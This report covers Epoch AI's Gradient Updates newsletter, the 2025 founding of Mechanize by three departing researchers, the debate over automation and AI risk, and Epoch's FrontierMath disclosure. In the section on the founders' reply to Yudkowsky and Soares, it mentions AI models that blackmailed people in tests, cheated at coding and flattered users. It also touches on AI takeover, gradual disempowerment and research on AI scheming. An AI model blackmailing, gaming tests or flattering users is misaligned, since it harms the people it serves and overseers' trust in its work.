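# Who writes Gradient Updates: Epoch AI's newsletter before and after the Mechanize departures

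## The newsletter, its first authors and their departure

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies where the technology is heading. It started in 2022 and usually publishes datasets and formal papers. Its *2024 Impact Report* lists, among other things, a paper on the limits of training language models on human-written text, another on algorithmic progress, and contributions to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

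In December 2024 Epoch added a looser newsletter of commentary, Gradient Updates. Ege Erdil, a senior researcher there, led it and wrote most of it. Four months later he left with two colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Their departure set off a dispute over Epoch's purpose and what its donors and readers had understood it to be. To judge whether the newsletter's arguments changed afterward, we need to know who had been writing it and what they had argued.

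### The format

On its page for *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI calls the issues "shorter, more opinionated commentary" and says they reflect their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. It endorses its reports more fully. An issue by Erdil is therefore evidence of what Erdil thought, but only weak evidence of what Epoch thought. The views in the newsletter could also change with its authors, even if Epoch's own views stayed the same.

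*Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024), dated 13 December, says the first issue came out a week earlier, on 6 December. It describes the newsletter as "led and mainly written by" Erdil. Each issue would cover one topic, less formally than a paper but with more substance than a news brief, and would leave out the week's investments and product releases. Epoch AI planned to publish an issue every week but fell somewhat short, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* counts 37 issues for the year.

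### What Erdil wrote

Erdil wrote the first issue, which covered American export controls on high-performance GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and the controls' effect on what Chinese companies could develop and deploy.

The second, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), reported that language models had stopped growing. Their size is usually given in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Erdil wrote that the leading models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. Had that trend continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

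Neither company had published these figures, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price, since a smaller model is cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, which came between them. Using an internal Epoch model of running costs, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He thought models had shrunk mainly because demand grew so much after ChatGPT took off that companies could save on running costs by training smaller models on more text. He did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave 80% odds that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

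Readers objected that price and speed should reveal a model's active parameters, not its total, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Erdil answered in the next issue, which Epoch AI published around 20 December. He argued that when a model has to generate text quickly, the bottleneck is reading parameters from memory and passing data between chips rather than arithmetic, and that a mixture of experts saves much less on those steps. He estimated that GPT-4 in that setting costs about as much to run as an ordinary model with 950 billion parameters, rather than the 275 billion that its arithmetic alone would suggest.

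This is technical commentary that could have appeared in an Epoch report. The fourth issue was more speculative, and in it Erdil turned from models to jobs. Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, roughly the reverse of what people expect. *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) starts from the difference in size between the human genome, which holds around 400 megabytes, and the brain, which holds something like 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify what a brain knows, and can carry only the brain's design, its method of learning and some basic instincts. Evolution has been improving these, and selection has acted longest and most strongly on old skills that matter to survival, such as seeing and moving. Those are the skills in which brains keep their biggest lead over AI.

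Erdil inferred from this a rough order in which AI would automate work. Early on, it would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, and arts that need no manual skill. It would take longer to automate the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would have liked.

He applied the same idea more broadly in March 2025. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) compared two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. The other starts from first principles: how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists for a task, and how many resources it takes to check whether an attempt succeeded. Erdil granted that extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks that AI already does passably. But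 he argued that it fails for tasks AI cannot do at all, and he expected most of the economic gains to come from those.

Erdil's chief example was the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of tasks exposed to language models. Of those, 23% would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on each of them is a productivity gain of 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil thought this estimate reasonable for a technology that amounted to "LLMs, but better". But he pointed out that in 2016 a well-known list of what AI could and could not do did not mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

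Erdil proposed the brain as a yardstick for abilities that AI does not have yet. It shows that about 10^15 operations a second, 10^24 operations of training and one lifetime of data are enough for human-level thought, given the right learning algorithm. On most tasks, AI developers already had the computing power and data but lacked the algorithm. Evolution found one with far less than 10^45 operations of search, while humanity had so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30. Erdil assumed that the search was equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude in between. If humanity's total grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude left above 10^30, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halved this to allow for errors in the model and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He added that the true figure should be significantly higher, because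 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the even spread, which Erdil chose because he had no good way to narrow the range. (Starting from 10^26 gives about 16% before the halving.) The estimate is best read as an argument that the chance is not negligible.

Erdil used both methods. In a February issue on the year ahead, he had extrapolated. He estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute was equivalent to about 17 months of better algorithms, and concluded that 2025 would bring more progress than the nearly two years since GPT-4. He expected large gains in mathematics and programming and much smaller ones in what he called boring skills, such as keeping track of a long task or adapting a plan when circumstances change. He predicted that most of AI's economic value would come from these boring skills.

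### The other authors

Barnett wrote occasional issues about economics. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) asked whether the standard reassurance that two centuries of automation have raised wages would still hold with AGI, meaning AI that can stand in for human workers generally. A second issue, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, followed on 28 February. In it, Barnett gave AI a 60% chance of beating top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. He also expected it to lag badly at ordinary computer work, and he doubted that reasoning models would automate all AI research within a few years.

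Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, was already writing for the newsletter before the departure. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) came out on 7 February, almost ten weeks before the Mechanize announcement, and both Windows Central's *Shockingly, ChatGPT doesn't consume as much power as previously thought* and Birchtree's *New estimates have ChatGPT using 10x less power than previously thought* credit the work to him. He estimated that a typical query takes 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure then in circulation. He assumed an answer of 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, which would take one H100 chip, drawing about 1,050 watts, roughly one second. He took the parameter count from the top of the range in Erdil's second issue and thanked Erdil for substantial help with the research.

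Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch and its associate director, was the most senior of the three who left, but he wrote none of the issues from these months whose author is known. He later wrote with the other two at Mechanize. Their essay *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes up Barnett's point about wages falling below subsistence and argues that most people would still end up far better off.

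The table sets out the issues from before the announcement, with the grounds for naming each author.

| Date | Subject | Author | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2024 | US export controls and China | Erdil | Launch notice |
| 13 Dec 2024 | Shrinking frontier models | Erdil | Byline |
| About 20 Dec 2024 | Running mixture-of-experts models | Erdil | Author refers to the 13 Dec issue as his own |
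| 27 Dec 2024 | Moravec's paradox | Erdil | Byline |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek's changes to the Transformer | Erdil | Bibliography on Gwern.net |
| 24 Jan 2025 | AGI and wages | Barnett | Byline |
| Early 2025 | Cost of training DeepSeek-R1 | Erdil | Barnett's issue of 28 Feb |
| 7 Feb 2025 | ChatGPT's energy use | You | Press coverage |
| Feb 2025 | AI progress in the year ahead | Erdil | Barnett's issue of 28 Feb |
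| 28 Feb 2025 | Reasoning models | Barnett | Bibliography entry |
| 7 Mar 2025 | Extrapolation and first principles | Erdil | Byline |

Going by bylines alone, Erdil wrote three issues and Barnett one. Including issues attributed on other evidence, the totals are eight for Erdil, two for Barnett and one for You. These eleven are not the whole run, since nineteen Fridays fell between the first issue and the announcement. At least one issue from early 2025 is missing from the count. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* replied to commentators who thought DeepSeek's efficiency would shrink the market for chips, but its author is unconfirmed. The proportions could therefore change, though the eleven fit the launch notice's description of a newsletter that was mainly Erdil's.

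### The announcement of Mechanize

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced their company on Thursday 17 April 2025, although some outlets give the 18th. They said that Mechanize would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data, and that its eventual goal was to automate the entire economy. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task in which an AI model acts and learns from the score it receives. The founders wanted theirs to cover what people do in their jobs, including long tasks with no clear test of success.

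Barnett's February issue largely explains why anyone would want such a product. He wrote that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check answers, as it can with a mathematical proof. Most valuable work is harder to check. In video editing, his example, the software manuals are online, but a good editor's judgement isn't written down anywhere, and finding out whether a particular cut works is slow and expensive. He expected the shortage of such data to hold back the automation of most jobs for a long time. Seven weeks later he was co-founding a company to supply that data. The founders' wider argument for broad automation, meaning AI that does ordinary jobs across the economy, drew on the same view of where the value lay.

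They said their backers were the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch.

The number of people who left Epoch is slightly less clear than most accounts suggest. In a statement that June, Epoch wrote that Besiroglu and "three other employees" had left. Two of the three were Erdil and Barnett, but it is unclear who the third was. Another issue of the newsletter by Erdil appeared on 26 April, nine days after the announcement.

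## The case against Mechanize and the founders' case for it

The launch angered many people who worry about advanced AI. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Part of the anger was about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought the Epoch researchers had clearly presented themselves as caring about safety. But many critics thought this was a harmful company for anyone to start.

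### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, gathered many of the replies in *You Better Mechanize* and added his own. In their announcement, the founders complained that models were unreliable, coped badly with long contexts and could not carry out long plans. The critics' main argument was that these failings also held back dangerous AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that autonomy looked like the part of general intelligence that would take longest to arrive, and that Mechanize was pushing directly towards it. Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk, added that skills of this kind complement raw reasoning, so the better AI gets at finishing a job, the stronger the incentive to race for AI that reasons better.

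Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the automation of labour and a runaway growth in AI's intelligence "inextricably linked". People do AI research mostly at a computer, so a system that can replace any remote worker can also replace an AI researcher, and many copies of it could work on building its successor. Zvi thought speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence were decades away, but that if it were near, Mechanize would leave less time to prepare and make a good outcome less likely.

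Another worry applies even if AI never improves itself in a sudden burst. Kulveit wrote that automating the economy with no answer to "gradual disempowerment" was no wiser than building superintelligence with no plan for controlling it. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose control of their future as the economy and the state stop needing them. One effective altruist described how this could happen. Today the powerful usually gain more by trading with other people than by robbing them, because those people's work is valuable. If machines do all the work more cheaply, people will have no labour to sell, but they may still own land and capital that others could take. Humans treat most animals in roughly this way. People's safety would then depend on whether AI systems, and whoever controls them, chose to leave them alone.

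### Where the founders expected the value

The founders' case begins with an economic argument, which Erdil and Barnett made in the Gradient Updates issue *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* in March 2025, the month before the launch. They disagreed with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all stressed faster research and development as a main benefit of AI.

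Erdil and Barnett looked first at past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. About 0.8 points of that was growth in total factor productivity, which is what remains after allowing for extra capital and labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded R&D with only 0.2 points. Erdil and Barnett added about the same for public research, which is a quarter of R&D spending but probably does more for people outside the project. The total of 0.4 points is roughly a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. More capital per worker accounted for around half, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

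Erdil and Barnett next asked how much AI would add to output by doing different kinds of work. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. For labour in the US it is about 0.6, which they put at around five times the figure for R&D. The economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They considered the objection that official statistics understate what research contributes, but replied that even if research drove all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

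AI research could be an exception, because AI might speed up its own development. In what Erdil and Barnett call a "software-only singularity", AI researchers improve AI's algorithms, the same chips can then run more AI researchers, and the cycle repeats. Earlier work at Epoch had found this about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But researchers also need experiments, which require chips. How soon a shortage of chips would stop the cycle depends on how easily effort can replace experiments, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research. Between labour and capital in American manufacturing it is about 0.7, and at that level, they wrote, the cycle would end before software became ten times as efficient.

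A standard production function shows how such a limit works. Let R be research effort and E experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.7, research output is (½R^−0.43 + ½E^−0.43)^−2.33. If E stays at 1 while R grows without limit, output approaches 0.5^−2.33, or about 5, so unlimited AI researchers would make research at most about five times as fast. That would rule out an endless explosion, but a fivefold speed-up is still very large for anyone worried about having too little time.

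In the last step of their argument, they examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight tasks needed skills such as handling equipment or directing long studies. They reasoned that AI able to do the whole job could already do most other jobs, so they expected it to automate a large share of ordinary work before it took over research. The example suits their argument better than AI research would, since medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials and AI researchers mostly don't.

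Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI companies would earn more from automating ordinary office work than from building "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoners. They also expected visible waves of job losses, over years or even decades, to change public opinion well before AI transformed science. Barnett called Mechanize a big bet on this view.

### Objections to the March issue

One effective altruist admired the issue but thought AI research might be among the first remote jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the AI is expensive to run. In research, unlike surgery, an occasional brilliant idea can make up for many failures. Few regulations protect the job, and AI companies understand it better than any other. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* similarly predicts that companies will put their best people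 on the AI skills that speed up their own research, that other skills will lag by a year or two, and that teachers and novelists will then face a more abrupt change than researchers did.

Other readers objected to the word "value". One commenter on Barnett's LessWrong post *Most AI value will come from broad automation* asked whether curing all disease wasn't worth more than any gain in output. Barnett replied that he meant, more specifically, that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by significantly less than automating labour broadly.

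The growth figures support that claim, but the claim has little bearing on danger. A country that automated only its research on AI, chips and weapons might become much more powerful while adding little to its output. The March issue therefore explains why Mechanize might make money. To show that founding it was good, the founders also had to argue that faster automation would leave people better off and that AI was unlikely to turn against them.

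### Growth, wages and takeover

According to Dyos, Besiroglu first argued that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. He said that if wages did fall, people would still have rents, dividends and welfare. The claim that wages would rise fits poorly with a plan to automate everything, since a fully automated economy would have no such roles. Erdil gave a more consistent answer in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an episode of the podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize. Erdil said wages would probably rise at first and eventually fall, and that people would then live on the capital they owned. He and Besiroglu expected the economy to grow by something like 30% a year.

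Zvi replied that property rights have never been secure over the long run and would be less so once AI had overtaken its human owners. Critics made the same point about trade, and growth doesn't resolve the problem, because a richer economy helps only the people who keep a share of it. The founders favoured measures such as a universal basic income, but The Decoder noted in *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* that they had no concrete plan for the transition.

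Barnett made the moral case most directly. He argued that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. He added that he would have held this view even if he had expected a software singularity, so his moral case for the company did not depend on the March issue. On the podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu were unsure whether speeding up AI made a good long-run outcome more or less likely. They thought people should give less weight to a distant future they cannot predict, and that delay does known harm because people die every year whom better technology might have saved.

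The disagreement is partly moral. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may reasonably accept some risk to get AI sooner, while someone who gives future generations equal weight will see the same uncertainty as a reason to wait, because extinction is irreversible.

Seven months after the launch, the founders defended their view of the risk in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them wanting things like ice cream. The founders called this a poor comparison because evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in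 its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They thought training was more like a child learning from its culture, and children usually pick up the values around them.

The founders also disputed the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares cite for alien drives in AI, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or flattered users. They replied that these vices are human and rare. They also rejected the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expected AI to pass through a long middle stage, as powerful as a company like Microsoft but unable to conquer the world, in which developers could find and fix problems. They pointed out that developers had already made chatbots far more controllable this way.

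Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this. Developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could win a conflict. The founders answered that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a colleague who brings in cookies. That is a fair reply to a claim of near-certain doom. But if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the book would be wrong and there would still be a strong reason not to hurry. The essay does not show that the chance is lower.

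On the podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu also argued that AI systems would have little to gain from a violent takeover, because they would already be acquiring a growing share of the world's resources peacefully. This gradual shift is what Kulveit and others who fear gradual disempowerment want to prevent.

Another Mechanize essay, *The future of AI is already written*, argued that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses, and that resistance can only delay it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answered that people can decide which technologies to develop first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objected that the founders ignored humanity's growing ability to act deliberately. Even Keller, who shares much of their determinism, complained in *Water Above the Ocean* that they spent only a paragraph and a half on whether the automated world would be good. Inevitability would not settle the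 dispute, because the timing of automation would still determine how long people have to prepare.

### What Mechanize built and sold

Six weeks after the launch, the founders chose software engineering as their first target. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), they proposed training models on records of professionals at work and then using reinforcement learning in realistic simulated workplaces. They wrote that the environments then available were crude, and compared training in them to learning software engineering with no internet access and at most two colleagues. Scoring was also difficult because passing tests does not show that other engineers will be able to maintain the code.

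Mechanize says on its website that it sells these environments to "the leading AI labs", which it does not name. It trains no models and plans no consumer products. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that runs games for the Game Boy Advance handheld console. A month earlier the company had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

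In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would keep its technology, and Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop models. Google had completed its hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The $1.5 billion figure comes from the negotiations, so the final price may have differed.

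In the spring of 2025, one investor defended Mechanize by saying that the "geniuses in a data center" the big AI companies wanted were far more worrying than economically useful AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, likewise hoped for specialised tools instead of general superintelligence. Ngo answered that few companies had ever pitched a less specialised product, and others pointed out that training environments could serve both goals. The critics were largely right, because Mechanize started with software engineering, which AI companies use in their own research, and sold its work to those companies. Barnett argued in defence that software is a large and growing part of the white-collar wage bill. That is true, but a lab can still use the same skill to build better AI.

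Other defenders thought one startup would change little, since ambitious AI companies appear all the time and most fail. Mechanize had plenty of rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and support staff, had raised $43 million, and Palazzolo reported in The Information that Fleet, another seller of environments, was in talks at a valuation of around $750 million. AI labs would have bought such environments without Mechanize. But Google was considering a very large payment for this team's help, so it presumably expected more than a negligible gain. The defence also weakens the founders' own case, because if Mechanize hardly sped AI up, it hardly brought forward the benefits meant to justify it.

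### Automating AI research: the view in 2026

Erdil and Barnett had argued that developers had already automated parts of research, including much of the programming, without dramatically speeding it up. But in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be doing AI research without people by the end of 2028. He based this estimate on public information and said he reached it reluctantly.

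That October, David Owen and Lynette Bye asked in Gradient Updates whether AI could automate AI R&D yet. Epoch AI published the issue under the line "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their answer does not contradict Clark, who was writing about what would happen by 2028.

Even if Clark proves right, the March issue's argument could still be correct. Erdil and Barnett claimed that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can do a researcher's whole job, and those jobs could still be automated first. AI that does its own research also wouldn't be enough for a software-only singularity, which depends on how far that research can go without more chips.

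Knowing when AI research will be automated would not settle where AI's economic value comes from either. To test the founders' thesis, economists would have to compare the extra output from automating research with that from automating other work, and faster AI research could eventually raise both.

Clark's forecast matters more for timing, which Zvi thought the dispute depended on. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI that could do any remote job only around 2045, though Barnett had a shorter timeline and, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, expected rapid economic growth around 2035 to 2040. Besiroglu accepted on Patel's podcast that if AI that could do any remote job arrived in 2027, an intelligence explosion would be quite likely. Clark has a stake in the industry and may be wrong, but anyone who gives his forecast a serious chance will find it hard to defend Mechanize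 on the ground that dangerous AI is still decades away.

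## Did Epoch mislead its donors and readers?

After Mechanize launched, some critics felt that Epoch had let donors worried about AI risk believe it shared their aims. Those donors had helped pay the people who went on to found Mechanize, a company that would speed AI up. Defenders replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation and had delivered the research it promised on where AI was heading.

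### What Epoch told its donors

Epoch's founders announced it in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. They planned to study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They hoped this would help grant-makers, policymakers and technical researchers make better decisions about AI, but they didn't promise to slow AI down or make it safe.

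Epoch's main donor nevertheless counted the work as part of its effort on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch $1.96 million in June 2022. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI". Open Philanthropy put a $6.9 million grant to Epoch under the same heading in 2023.

Early that year Epoch returned to the forum to ask for $6.07 million, enough to keep it going until September 2025. It said it wanted to enable better governance and to study which levers could influence AI progress. It was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One forum member conceded that Epoch had not explicitly appealed to people working on AI safety in these posts, but thought readers could fairly assume that Epoch shared their purpose when it asked them for money without any disclaimer. Many people did assume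 this, including Zvi, who called Epoch an "AI Safety organization", and Dyos, who called it an industry watchdog.

People who read Epoch closely had some reason for doubt. In a comment on the founding announcement, someone asked how Epoch would avoid getting people excited about building ever larger models. Epoch replied that its staff had dropped projects or cut material at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic. But it added that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such things openly, and that talk of scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more.

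At least one donor worried that Epoch's work might encourage companies to race, but gave anyway. On *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, Epoch's donation page on Manifund, the donor guessed that this effect was small because most people already knew AI mattered. The donor also praised the new newsletter. Epoch had seemed wrong to use the total rather than the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, but the donor found a later issue defending the choice compelling. The donation was a token one, but the donor clearly understood it as paying for information.

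Tao Lin, who had talked with the three founders over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote. Besiroglu denied that the founders had belonged to the AI-safety community, but Ngo thought they had benefited from it so much that his criticism still applied.

On this evidence, many people had the wrong impression of Epoch, but Epoch probably didn't set out to deceive them. It could have corrected the impression much earlier, and it was raising money and recruiting staff from among the people who held it.

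One forum member asked whether Epoch might owe donors some of their money back. It had raised funds in 2023 to spend as late as 2025, and its views might have changed in between. The member argued that if donors would not have given so far ahead had they known this, Epoch might have a duty to return what was left or pass it to another charity. A progressive campaign group that turned moderate, for example, shouldn't spend progressives' donations on promoting its new position. The member granted that any change at Epoch was smaller than that, and that donors had arguably got the forecasts they paid for. Another member asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had just shifted its focus to AI, should then refund its donors too. The case for a refund would be much stronger if Epoch had broken a specific commitment, and nobody in the discussion cited one.

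Epoch's behaviour at the launch added to the suspicion. It reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which one critic took as tacit endorsement. According to Dyos, Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". During that time, two founders of a private company would be working at the charity whose research was closest to their product.

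Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks, the tests Epoch builds to measure what AI can do. Donors had paid for some of this work. In January 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about the race to build advanced AI, directed $200,000 to a pilot for a new Epoch benchmark. He wrote in *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, on Manifund, that better benchmarks would help people forecast when AGI would arrive. If Mechanize got such work cheaply, Epoch, a charity, would be subsidising a startup.

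### The FrontierMath disclosure

Epoch had already lost some trust that winter over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it announced in November 2024. To keep the answers out of AI training data, Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

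OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. In January a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the delay and to second-hand reports that OpenAI also had the answers. The press soon covered the story, for example in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

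Epoch then gave its own account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

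This is the clearest case of Epoch misleading people, and Epoch largely admitted fault. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to work for an AI company, or asked it for more money than they would ask of a charity. Besiroglu apologised in the comments on the LessWrong post and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

He also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Critics replied that a company can use a test to improve its models without training on it. If it has the answers, it can test many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. A company that has to send finished models to Epoch for marking learns much less. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The short time between the benchmark's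 creation and o3's announcement makes that plausible, but the researcher's statement was less reassuring about later models.

Some of the same people were involved in FrontierMath and Mechanize. Besiroglu apologized in January and announced Mechanize in April. Nat Friedman, who had paid for FrontierMath's pilot, invested in the startup. Epoch was also developing a benchmark of how well AI uses a computer, and in January a staff member would say only that it would probably stay private and under Epoch's control. Three months later, Mechanize announced that its environments would cover computer use. These facts help explain why Habryka's question seemed reasonable, though they don't show that Epoch's work went to Mechanize.

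### Sevilla's views on AI risk

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's co-founder and director, answered critics on the forum and on X. He said that he was not joining Mechanize, and that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks but had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He was not very concerned that AI would seize power violently, but he worried about gradual disempowerment and about a few people gaining too much power. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humanity overall at 15%, and on balance he supported faster development.

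Part of his reason was personal. He wanted his family and friends to benefit, and for his older relatives it might matter a great deal whether AI transformed the economy in 10 years or 20. He would not accept a delay of 100 years even if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He added that he didn't think anyone faced this choice.

Habryka held a January remark against Sevilla, who had written that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were "worth investigating and preparing for". According to a forum member, Sevilla also called slowing AI down a mistake that same month. The two positions are compatible, since someone can see a 15% risk and still think delay would be worse. A donor who read only the first statement could easily have misjudged what Sevilla wanted done about the risk.

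Several forum members objected to the talk of family. One argued that people who work on AI impose risks on others who never agreed to them, and so have a professional duty to be impartial, much as a politician should not give extra weight to how a law affects their own mother. Another replied that Epoch's work could not help Sevilla's relatives in particular, because faster AI would reach them only by reaching everyone, and that nobody objects when a politician hopes to make a better world for their children. On this reading, Sevilla simply gave more weight to people alive now than to future generations, as many people do.

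The first commenter replied that people over 50 or so have more to gain from getting AI soon and may rationally accept more risk for it than the young would, so favouring one's older relatives means favouring their age group. That is a fair criticism of Sevilla's reasoning about how fast AI should arrive. It would be a stronger criticism of Epoch if the critics in this exchange had identified a forecast or dataset that his preferences had distorted, but they didn't.

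Sevilla said that Epoch's staff held many views and that his were not the organisation's. He disagreed with *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of very rapid AI progress, but pointed out that both relied heavily on Epoch's work. Epoch's data were evidently useful to people far more alarmed than he was. Still, a director has a lot of influence over what an organisation studies and which clients it takes on.

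### "What is Epoch?"

On 5 June 2025, seven weeks after the launch, Sevilla set out Epoch AI's position in *What is Epoch?* He wrote that its mission was to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for the world, and the organisation was "decidedly neutral". It would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to inform the public.

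He also wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator". People had left to work on AI safety as well as to start Mechanize. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had started Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users and how to control them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Epoch exists to produce companies like Mechanize, but it has little bearing on what donors knew when they gave.

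Epoch's purpose had been much the same in 2022, when its founders set out to track AI and forecast its progress. But they had presented this as help for people working on AI strategy, whereas Sevilla now described a service for everyone, including AI developers. He also said explicitly that Epoch was neutral, which the founders had not done. A donor could have inferred from the 2022 announcement that Epoch was not a campaign group, but not that it would consider a project that sped up AI no worse than one that slowed it down.

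One LessWrong reader doubted the premise of Epoch's mission, which was Sevilla's belief that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions. The reader replied that three of Epoch's own staff, who knew far more than most people, had just made "an incredibly bad decision". This counts against Sevilla's belief only if founding Mechanize was a mistake, but it does show that people with the same information can want very different things.

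On Habryka's question, Sevilla wrote that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a deal with them "at a fair price". He didn't say whether it had done so with Mechanize, and no such deal appears to be public. Epoch AI's *Funders* doesn't list Mechanize as a partner, but Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it might not count a sale to former staff as a partnership.

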